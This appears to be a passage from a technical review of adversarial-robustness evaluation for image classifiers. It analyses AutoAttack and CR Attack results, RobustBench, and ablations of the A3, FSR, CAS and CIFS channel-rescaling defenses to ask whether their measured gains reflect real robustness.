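AutoAttack gives an upper bound on robust accuracy, as any attack does. Write $R$ for a network's true robust accuracy, $U$ for its accuracy under AutoAttack, and $s = U - R$ for the share of images on which AutoAttack fails although an adversarial example exists. This share can't be negative. The true gain from a module is then

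$$R_{\text{module}} - R_{\text{plain}} = \big(U_{\text{module}} - U_{\text{plain}}\big) - \big(s_{\text{module}} - s_{\text{plain}}\big).$$

The measured gain of 3.00 points is correct only if AutoAttack misses the same share of images on both networks. If it misses 1 percent of images on the plain network and 4 percent on the network with A3, the true gain is zero.

For plain networks $s$ is probably small, because adversarial training makes the loss easy to optimize and newer attacks find few extra adversarial examples. For modules, the step from the Ensemble measure to AutoAttack gives an idea of how far the two shares can differ. On ResNet-18 with plain adversarial training and CIFAR-10, Gonçalves and colleagues found these drops:

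| Network | Ensemble accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain AT | 46.05 | 44.28 | 1.77 |
| FSR | 47.67 | 45.92 | 1.75 |
| CAS | 46.97 | 43.40 | 3.57 |
| A3 | 51.04 | 47.28 | 3.76 |
| CIFS | 47.55 | 43.65 | 3.90 |

The four attacks in the Ensemble measure missed about twice as many vulnerable images on CAS, CIFS and A3 as on the plain network. An attack stronger than AutoAttack might again find more vulnerable images on these three. FSR's drop matches the plain network's, which is mildly encouraging.

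AutoAttack also treats the network as a single function from an image to logits, with no term for an auxiliary classifier or a mask. This makes the published CAS scores puzzling. When Yan and colleagues aimed ordinary PGD at the final logits of their CAS network, accuracy stayed at 88 percent, but their partial AutoAttack lowered it to 42.70 percent. That is close to the 43.22 percent they got by aiming PGD-100 at one auxiliary classifier.

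They may have given AutoAttack the auxiliary logits, or its better step-size rule and different losses may have avoided the misleading gradient. Neither they nor Bai and colleagues specify which logits AutoAttack used. A careful evaluator would run it on both sets of logits and count an image as robust only if the final prediction stays correct under every perturbation from both runs.

FSR and A3 have no auxiliary classifier at test time, but their masks are steep functions of the scores. Three of AutoAttack's four attacks differentiate through the mask, so a flat stretch in it would hinder all three. Gonçalves and colleagues report that Square Attack, the only one that doesn't use gradients, was the weakest of the four against A3, and they take this as a sign that the gradients are useful. This result rules out the pattern that Croce and Hein found in the network by Xiao and colleagues,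 where Square Attack did much better than the gradient attacks. The mask could still have a hidden weakness, though, because Square Attack uses only the model's final outputs and may stop well before it finds the right combination of changes.

Randomness could be another problem for A3, because its mask includes random draws during training. Kim and colleagues say they replace such draws with a fixed number when they test FSR, but Gonçalves and colleagues do not mention doing so for A3. If the draws remain at test time, the standard version of AutoAttack is unsuitable because it does not average gradients over the randomness. AutoAttack has a separate version for random defenses. It should be easy to check whether the draws remain by looking at the released A3 code.

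### Newer attacks and RobustBench

Researchers have since built attacks that are slightly stronger than AutoAttack and much faster. The Constraint Relaxation Attack (CR Attack) by Pan and colleagues temporarily lets the perturbation exceed the size limit, which helps it leave points where an ordinary search would get stuck. It starts with a large step size and halves it every 30 steps. For the first ten steps of each interval, the perturbation may exceed the limit by one step size, so with a limit of $8/255$ it can reach $12/255$ at first. After every step, the attack clips a copy of the image to the real limit and tests whether that copy fools the network, so the adversarial examples it returns are within the limit.

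Pan and colleagues compared CR Attack with AutoAttack on 105 robust networks. CR Attack reduced accuracy further on 95 of them and needed, on average, 38 times fewer forward passes and 16 times fewer backward passes. The difference in accuracy was mostly between 0.05 and 0.2 points. On one network, CR Attack found every adversarial example AutoAttack found and 18 more among the 10,000 test images. They then ran AutoAttack on those 18 images with 100 random seeds, and it failed on ten of them with every seed.

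These results suggest that AutoAttack comes close to the best available attacks on ordinary adversarially trained networks. The largest differences among the reported CIFAR-10 results were 0.71 points, for a network that uses adaptive smoothing, and 0.52 points, for one that weights training images differently. Nobody seems to have run CR Attack on CAS, CIFS, FSR or A3. Adding it to the tests would take little extra computation, but like AutoAttack it attacks only the final logits, so it could miss the same weaknesses.

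The 105 networks come from RobustBench, the main public leaderboard for robust image classifiers, which uses AutoAttack as its standard test. RobustBench accepts only networks that make deterministic predictions, have generally non-zero gradients and run no optimization loop at test time, because AutoAttack is less reliable on others. As described, CAS, CIFS and FSR meet these conditions, as does A3 without its random draws. If another attack produces a lower score, RobustBench records that score as well. In Pan and colleagues' list, these corrections never exceed 0.06 points.

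The best scores on that list were 73.71 percent on CIFAR-10 and 42.67 percent on CIFAR-100, both at the usual limit of $8/255$, and 59.64 percent on ImageNet at a limit of $4/255$. The list shows 50 networks: the top 30 of 60 for CIFAR-10, 15 of 30 for CIFAR-100 and 5 of 15 for ImageNet. None of the four modules appears among them, and their published scores would not have qualified them.

Much of the gap comes from training data. A WideResNet-28-10 on the list reached 67.31 percent on CIFAR-10 after training with extra images generated by a diffusion model. A3 raised the slightly deeper WideResNet-34-10 from 48.18 to 51.62 percent. Adding data has therefore brought far larger gains than any of the modules. It is unknown whether a module would still add two or three points to a network trained on so much more data. Extra data also reduces robust overfitting, so a module that helps mainly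 by limiting overfitting should help less there.

One method on the list, MeanSparse by Amini and colleagues, resembles the channel defenses. It makes the features of a trained network sparser by suppressing variation around their mean. It ranked second on CIFAR-10, with 72.08 percent under AutoAttack and 71.85 percent under CR Attack. The score alone does not show what the suppression adds, because the starting network is already very robust.

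## How much of the gain comes from the channel scores

A module that rescales activations also adds parameters and loss terms and changes how the rest of the network trains, so a gain in robust accuracy doesn't show that the scores picked out the right channels. Ablation studies, which remove or replace one part at a time, can separate these effects. The A3, FSR, CAS and CIFS papers all include ablations, but only the A3 and FSR papers used AutoAttack to evaluate theirs.

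### A3 with the rescaling switched off

Gonçalves and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 with A3 on CIFAR-10, then ran the same weights in several modes. All figures are percentages of images classified correctly.

| Network | Clean | PGD-20 | C&W | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain AT | 85.04 | 49.12 | 48.19 | 44.28 |
| A3, normal use | 84.37 | 58.66 | 52.33 | 47.28 |
| A3, rescaling off | 85.11 | 51.56 | 51.62 | 46.72 |
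| A3, masked channels set to zero | 85.04 | 51.02 | 51.22 | 46.55 |
| A3, amplified copy | 84.16 | 50.38 | 50.69 | 45.92 |
| A3, only masked channels kept | 32.40 | 19.65 | 16.34 | 15.13 |

A3 was 3.00 points more accurate than plain adversarial training under AutoAttack. Switching off the rescaling lowered its accuracy by only 0.56 points, so the other 2.44 points come from the trained weights. Under PGD-20, the weights again account for 2.44 points, but the rescaling adds another 7.10. Even the amplified copy, which strengthens the channels that A3 normally shrinks, was 1.64 points more accurate under AutoAttack than the network with plain adversarial training.

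Suppressing the masked channels can hardly explain the 7.10-point gain. Setting them to zero suppresses them more than attenuation does, yet PGD-20 accuracy was slightly lower than with no rescaling. Gonçalves and colleagues take the poor result of zeroing as a sign that discarding non-robust features loses useful information. But the network keeps all of that information when the rescaling is off, and it still scores 7 points less than in normal use.

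Attenuation also shrinks the unmasked channels, and with them the logits. This can weaken PGD because of how cross-entropy weighs the wrong classes. With $p_i$ for the probability of class $i$, the gradient is

$$\nabla_x \text{CE} = \sum_{i\neq y} p_i\,\nabla_x (z_i - z_y).$$

Suppose two wrong classes have logits of 3 and 1. The attack weighs the first about 7.4 times as heavily as the second, since $e^2\approx 7.4$. If the module halves all the logits, the ratio falls to 2.7, and the attack uses more of its limited perturbation on a class it is unlikely to reach. The margin loss in C&W involves only the wrong class with the highest logit, whatever the scale. The table fits this explanation, since the rescaling added only 0.71 points under C&W.

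The confidence figures are also consistent with this explanation. On correctly classified clean images, the network gave its prediction an average probability of 95 percent in amplified mode and 71 percent in normal use. Evaluators could easily test the explanation by multiplying the A3 network's logits by a constant before running PGD-20. This changes no prediction, so if accuracy fell from 58.66 percent toward 51.56, most of the apparent benefit of rescaling would be due to a flaw in the attack.

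Gonçalves and colleagues also retrained the network with parts of A3 changed. They tried seven other formulas for the scaling factors, four of which swap the treatment of masked and unmasked channels. Accuracy ranged from 51.50 to 58.16 percent under PGD-20, but only from 46.13 to 46.88 percent under AutoAttack. Replacing the ranking loss with an extra cross-entropy term on the attenuated copy gave 46.73 percent under AutoAttack, and rounding the mask to 0 or 1 gave 46.83. With neither the ranking loss nor a substitute, accuracy was 45.41 percent, still 1.1 points better than plain training. So A3's gain under AutoAttack depends little on the exact rescaling rule.

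Moving the module gave inconsistent results. With the module after the first block, ResNet-18 scored 47.02 percent under AutoAttack, almost as much as with the module after the last block. WideResNet-34-10 with the module after the first block scored 42.55 percent, 5.6 points less than the plain network. The two architectures may differ that much, but each result comes from one training run, so chance could account for some of the difference.

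### FSR with other ways of choosing activations

Kim and colleagues retrained FSR without its scores, and also without its correction. In their supplement, they replaced the learned scores with two simpler rules, one that corrected random activations and one that corrected the lowest ones. The Ensemble column combines the same four attacks as before.

| Version of the network | Ensemble | AutoAttack |
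|---|---|---|
| Plain AT | 45.51 | 44.11 |
| Correction of the lowest activations | 46.42 | – |
| Correction of random activations | 46.77 | – |
| High-scoring activations only, no correction | 47.32 | 44.96 |
| Correction of all activations, no scores | 47.60 | 45.47 |
| Complete FSR | 48.34 | 46.41 |

Under AutoAttack, the version without scores achieved 1.36 points of the complete module's 2.30-point gain. This version has no mask, so the module's output is simply

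$$\tilde f = f + R(f).$$

That is a residual block, like those that make up the rest of ResNet-18, trained with an auxiliary loss. More than half of FSR's gain therefore does not depend on identifying which activations are robust. The scores added 0.94 points under AutoAttack and 0.74 on the Ensemble measure. Sampling error is about half a point per network, and Kim and colleagues report no repeated runs.

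Extra capacity doesn't fully explain the gain either. Placing FSR after the first block lowered Ensemble accuracy to 44.89 percent, below plain training. Using two modules gave 46.91 percent, less than using one after the last block. If the gain came only from added parameters, the second module should not have lowered accuracy.

Kim and colleagues take the advantage of learned scores over random selection as evidence that the module identifies non-robust activations. That advantage was 1.57 points on the Ensemble measure, but random selection also did worse than correcting every activation, perhaps because it is hard to train a correction for a set of activations that keeps changing. Correcting every activation is the fairer baseline, and learned scores beat it by only half as much. The gap between learned and random selection also depends on the attack, and was 2.43 points under PGD-20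 and 0.36 under C&W.

Channel scores can help or hurt, depending on how they are learned and applied. Kim and colleagues normally train the Separation Net so that low-scoring activations predict the most likely wrong class. When they changed the target to an even spread over all classes, Ensemble accuracy fell from 48.34 to 47.90 percent, but clean accuracy rose from 81.46 to 85.16 percent. A third target, the average loss over all the wrong classes, gave an Ensemble accuracy of 47.42 percent, slightly below that of the version without scores. Rounding the scores to 0 or 1 was worse still, with an AutoAttack accuracy 1.2 points below that of the version without scores.

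### What remains in the "non-robust" part

Another test used the complete trained network but passed only one part of its features to the later layers. Under AutoAttack, the network scored 45.82 percent with only the features labeled robust and 28.39 percent with only those labeled non-robust. The mask therefore separates more reliable activations from less reliable ones, but this test doesn't establish that the less reliable ones are non-robust in the sense of Ilyas and colleagues.

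If every activation in that group lost or reversed its relation to the label under attack, an attacker should be able to push accuracy down to 10 percent, the rate of guessing, or lower. But the group still identified the right class almost three times as often as guessing would. A stronger attack might lower that figure, but given this result, "less robust" describes the group better than "non-robust".

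The mask itself could also carry information about the class. The Separation Net computes it from all the activations, including those it then assigns to the robust part. If the mask zeroes one set of positions for cats and another for ships, the pattern of zeros reveals something about the class. The 28.39 percent therefore measures the combined effect of the selected activations and the mask. Kim and colleagues could separate the two by applying one image's mask to another image's activations.

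After the correction, the "non-robust" part alone scored 44.52 percent, slightly more than the whole plain network. Kim and colleagues conclude that the Recalibration Net recovers useful cues. The result would also fit if the Recalibration Net, a small network, were reclassifying the image from its input and writing the answer back into the activations. Either way, the correction mattered little once training had finished, because dropping the "non-robust" part lowered the score by 0.59 points.

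### CAS and CIFS under weak attacks

Bai and colleagues tested a version of CAS that kept the auxiliary classifier and its loss but left out the suppression step, which multiplies the channels by the classifier's weights. Its accuracy under PGD-20 was 44.20 percent, compared with 46.50 for plain adversarial training and 48.88 for complete CAS. They concluded that the suppression step is essential.

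The 4.7-point gain in measured accuracy from adding suppression could come from a more robust network or a weaker attack. Only complete CAS has a mask that can switch in ways the gradient doesn't capture, so PGD-20 may be less effective against it than against the version without suppression.

The possible error is large enough to matter. Aiming PGD-20 at one auxiliary classifier instead of the joint loss lowered the accuracy of Yan and colleagues' CAS network by 4.5 points. The same drop would bring Bai and colleagues' network to 44.4 percent, level with the version without suppression. This is only an illustration, since the two networks have different numbers of modules. Repeating the ablation with an attack on the auxiliary classifier would show how much of the gain remains, but Bai and colleagues used only FGSM, PGD-20 and C&W.

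They also varied $\beta$, the weight on the auxiliary loss, from 0 to 20 in training, and robustness generally rose with it. The rise was steepest under C&W, the attack that had missed known adversarial examples on CAS networks, so it is weaker evidence of a real effect than such a trend would normally be.

Yan and colleagues compared three functions for turning relevance into a mask. Accuracy under PGD-20 was 49.87 percent with the sigmoid, 50.38 with the softplus and 51.23 with the softmax, against 46.64 for the plain network. They read this as confirming both ideas the functions were meant to test. But accuracy rises by only 0.5 and 0.9 points from one function to the next, in single runs measured at the last epoch. The plain network scored 50.64 percent at its best epoch, more than the sigmoid and softplus versions scored at their last.

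Other CIFS ablations suggest that the gain in robustness doesn't come from better scores. With a weight of 0.1 on the probes' loss, which should make the probes predict poorly, clean accuracy dropped by more than nine points, but accuracy under PGD-100 was still 1.6 points higher than the plain network's. In the second-to-last block, replacing the two-layer probe with a linear one lowered clean accuracy from 83.86 to 81.52 percent, but PGD-100 accuracy rose from 48.74 to 49.07.

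The number of modules mattered more. Adding a module only to the last block raised PGD-100 accuracy by 1.2 points, and adding one only to the block before it raised accuracy by 0.1, but using both raised it by 4.0. The second mask may refine the first, as Yan and colleagues suggest, or two masks may be harder to attack than one. Yan and colleagues report no version that has the probes but no mask, so the effect of the extra losses alone is unknown.

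### Scores compared with worst-case usefulness

CAS bases its scores on a class weight, CIFS on a local gradient, and FSR and A3 on a learned function of the activations. None of these scores directly measures robust usefulness, which Ilyas and colleagues define under the worst allowed perturbation of each image.

An invented channel shows how all three can go wrong. Suppose its activation is 1.0 on every image of class A and 0.2 on every image of class B, with equally many of each. An attacker can move it by up to 0.5. After scaling to mean zero and variance one, the channel has a perfect correlation of 1 with the label, but the attacker can shift it by $0.5/0.4=1.25$. Its worst-case usefulness is therefore

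$$1 - 1.25 = -0.25 .$$

Now suppose the training attack moved this channel by only 0.2 because other channels were easier to exploit. The training images then gave activations of 0.8 for A and 0.4 for B, and a cutoff at 0.6 separated them perfectly. Suppose also that the auxiliary classifier has weights of 1.0 for A and −0.4 for B and, with the help of other channels, predicts A whenever this channel's activation exceeds 0.6. The FSR-style score is $r=4(a-0.6)$, which gives a mask value of $\sigma(10r)$.

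| Image | Activation | CAS multiplier | CIFS relevance | FSR mask value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class A, clean | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 1.00 |
| Class A, attacked | 0.5 | −0.4 | 0.6 | 0.02 |
| Class B, clean | 0.2 | −0.4 | 0.6 | 0.00 |
| Class B, attacked | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.98 |

On a clean image of A, the channel does well on every score. On an attacked image of B, CAS multiplies the channel by the weight for A, and FSR marks it as robust and leaves it uncorrected. Both scores change because the module computes them from activations that the attacker controls. The CIFS relevance doesn't change, since A and B are always the top two classes here, but it is positive even though the attacker can reverse the channel.

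The three scores leave out how far an attacker can move the channel. In the final layer, a shift of $\Delta a_k$ changes the score of class $c$ by

$$\Delta z_c = w_{c,k}\,\Delta a_k .$$

A class weight or gradient gives only the first factor. It can even rank channels in the wrong order, because moving a channel by a given amount helps an attacker more when the channel's weight is large.

Adversarial training provides some protection by reducing the network's reliance on fragile channels, but only those that the training attack exploits. A learned score can also use patterns across many channels, which a single-channel example leaves out.

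Estimating worst-case usefulness takes little compute. An evaluator could run PGD against each channel's activation, lowering it on images of the class the channel supports and raising it on the others. For 512 channels, 1,000 images and 20 steps, this takes about ten million gradient computations, or roughly 15 minutes at the speed Kim and colleagues report for ResNet-18. The evaluator could then check whether channels with high scores are harder to reverse. None of the four papers reports such a check.

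### Ranking a network that has already been trained

Some defenses rank neurons or feature directions in a trained network without retraining it, so any gain must come from what happens at test time.

Kulkarni and Weng (2024), in *Interpretability-Guided Test-Time Adversarial Defense*, keep the neurons most important to the predicted class and mask the rest. One of their two rankings removes each neuron in turn and records how much the class score drops on images of that class. In the pooled last layer, removing channel $j$ lowers the score of class $c$ by $w_{c,j}a_j$, so the ranking there is

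$$\text{importance}_{c,j} = \mathbb{E}\big[w_{c,j}\,a_j(x) \,\big|\, y=c\big].$$

This improves on using the weight alone, as CAS does, because halving a channel's activation and doubling its weight leaves the importance unchanged. It still doesn't measure stability under attack. The other ranking uses CLIP, a model that matches images with text, to compare each neuron's activations with the class names. It takes two minutes instead of 28 for 512 neurons.

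The defense runs the network twice, first to predict the class and then with that class's mask. An attacker can target the first prediction, as in CAS, so Kulkarni and Weng average it over several noisy copies of the image. On networks from RobustBench, they report average gains of 2.6 points on CIFAR-10, 4.9 on CIFAR-100 and 2.8 on ImageNet. Under adaptive attacks, the average gain is 1.5 points. This is better evidence for masking than CAS offers, because the network's weights stay fixed, but some of the gain may come from averaging over noisy copies.

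Singh, Sabanayagam and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Feature Inference*, start from the formal definition. They rank directions, which are weighted combinations of channels, and remove the low-ranked ones from the final layer. Write $a(x)$ for the vector of pooled channels, $w_c$ for the final weights of class $c$, $\Sigma$ for the average of $a(x)a(x)^\top$ over clean images, and $M$ for a projection that keeps only some directions. Under their assumptions, the robustness $s_c(M)$ of the features that remain satisfies

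$$s_c(M) \;\ge\; w_c^\top \Sigma M w_c \;-\; L\,\Delta\,\|M\|\,\|w_c\|\sqrt{\sigma^2 + w_c^\top\Sigma w_c}.$$

Here $\Delta$ is the perturbation limit (on the total size of the change, not on each pixel), $L$ limits how fast the features can change with the image, and $\sigma^2$ bounds the noise in the labels. For an eigenvector $u$ of $\Sigma$ with eigenvalue $\lambda$, the first term becomes the score that they use in practice:

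$$\lambda\,(w_c^\top u)^2 .$$

The bound concerns worst-case usefulness, but the ranking depends only on clean data. Every projection has $\|M\|=1$, so the second term is the same whichever directions the defense keeps. A direction that the attacker can easily move therefore gets no lower score than an equally strong one that barely moves. If $L$ is large, the bound can also be negative for every direction, in which case it guarantees nothing.

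The ranking still has a reasonable argument behind it. The attacker can shift the features by at most $L\Delta$ in any direction, so a direction along which clean images already vary widely is relatively harder to reverse. Singh and colleagues report consistent gains under adaptive and transfer attacks. Unlike the image-dependent modules, their defense gives the attacker no mask to flip, because it changes the final weights once and then keeps them fixed.

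### Channels that mix several features

All of these rankings also face the problem of superposition that Gorton and Lewis raised, in which one channel carries several features. Ilyas and colleagues note that their definitions allow a useful non-robust feature to arise from a robust feature combined with a useless, fragile one. Let $r$ be a robust feature and $n$ a signal that says nothing about the label but is easy to manipulate. Consider two channels:

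$$a_1 = r + n, \qquad a_2 = n .$$

If the attacker can move $n$ far enough, the first channel is non-robust. The second is useless on its own. A defense that scores channels separately would suppress both, yet a linear layer with weights of 1 and −1 recovers the robust feature exactly, because $a_1-a_2=r$. Shrinking only one channel would bring $n$ back into that layer's output. Ilyas and colleagues say their relabeling experiment rules out such combinations as an explanation for its result, so combinations like this can't account for all non-robust features.

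Mixing does occur in real networks. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) finds that some non-robust features in standard classifiers are entangled with robust ones and others are not. At least some non-robust features respond to the same patterns in the data as robust features do.

Adversarial training may reduce the problem. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) argues that such training makes networks drop non-robust features, which leaves fewer features sharing the available space. On average, the dropped features had interfered more with other features than the remaining ones had. The paper also tests this explanation on synthetic data in which each feature is robust or non-robust by design. Scoring whole channels should work better in an adversarially trained network, where channels are less mixed, but the network should also contain fewer non-robust features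 for a defense module to suppress.

### Scores as an aid to training

Channel scores could be useful even if they don't measure robustness. Multiplying channels by uneven, changing factors may help the network learn better weights by keeping it from relying on only a few channels or by slowing robust overfitting. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, helps networks generalize without measuring any unit's quality.

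Several ablations support this reply. A3 kept four fifths of its AutoAttack gain with the rescaling off, and correcting random activations in FSR still raised Ensemble accuracy by 1.26 points. Bai and colleagues found that CAS also raised clean accuracy from 92.75 to 94.56 percent in training without adversarial examples. CIFS achieved most of its gain at the last epoch, where it could benefit from reduced overfitting.

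If the reply is correct, it may be better to remove the module after training. With the rescaling off, the A3 network was slightly more accurate than the plain one on clean images and 2.44 points more accurate under AutoAttack, and attackers could no longer exploit its mask. There would also be less doubt about its robustness, because the finished network would be an ordinary ResNet-18, the kind of model on which AutoAttack is most reliable.

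The reply would still need a comparison with simpler training aids such as early stopping and label smoothing. It would also need a control in which researchers shuffle the multipliers among the channels during training, then remove the module and run AutoAttack on the result. If the shuffled version did as well as the original, uneven rescaling would be enough to explain the gain. If the original did better, its scores would contain information that helps training, though they might not identify the channels an attacker can reverse.
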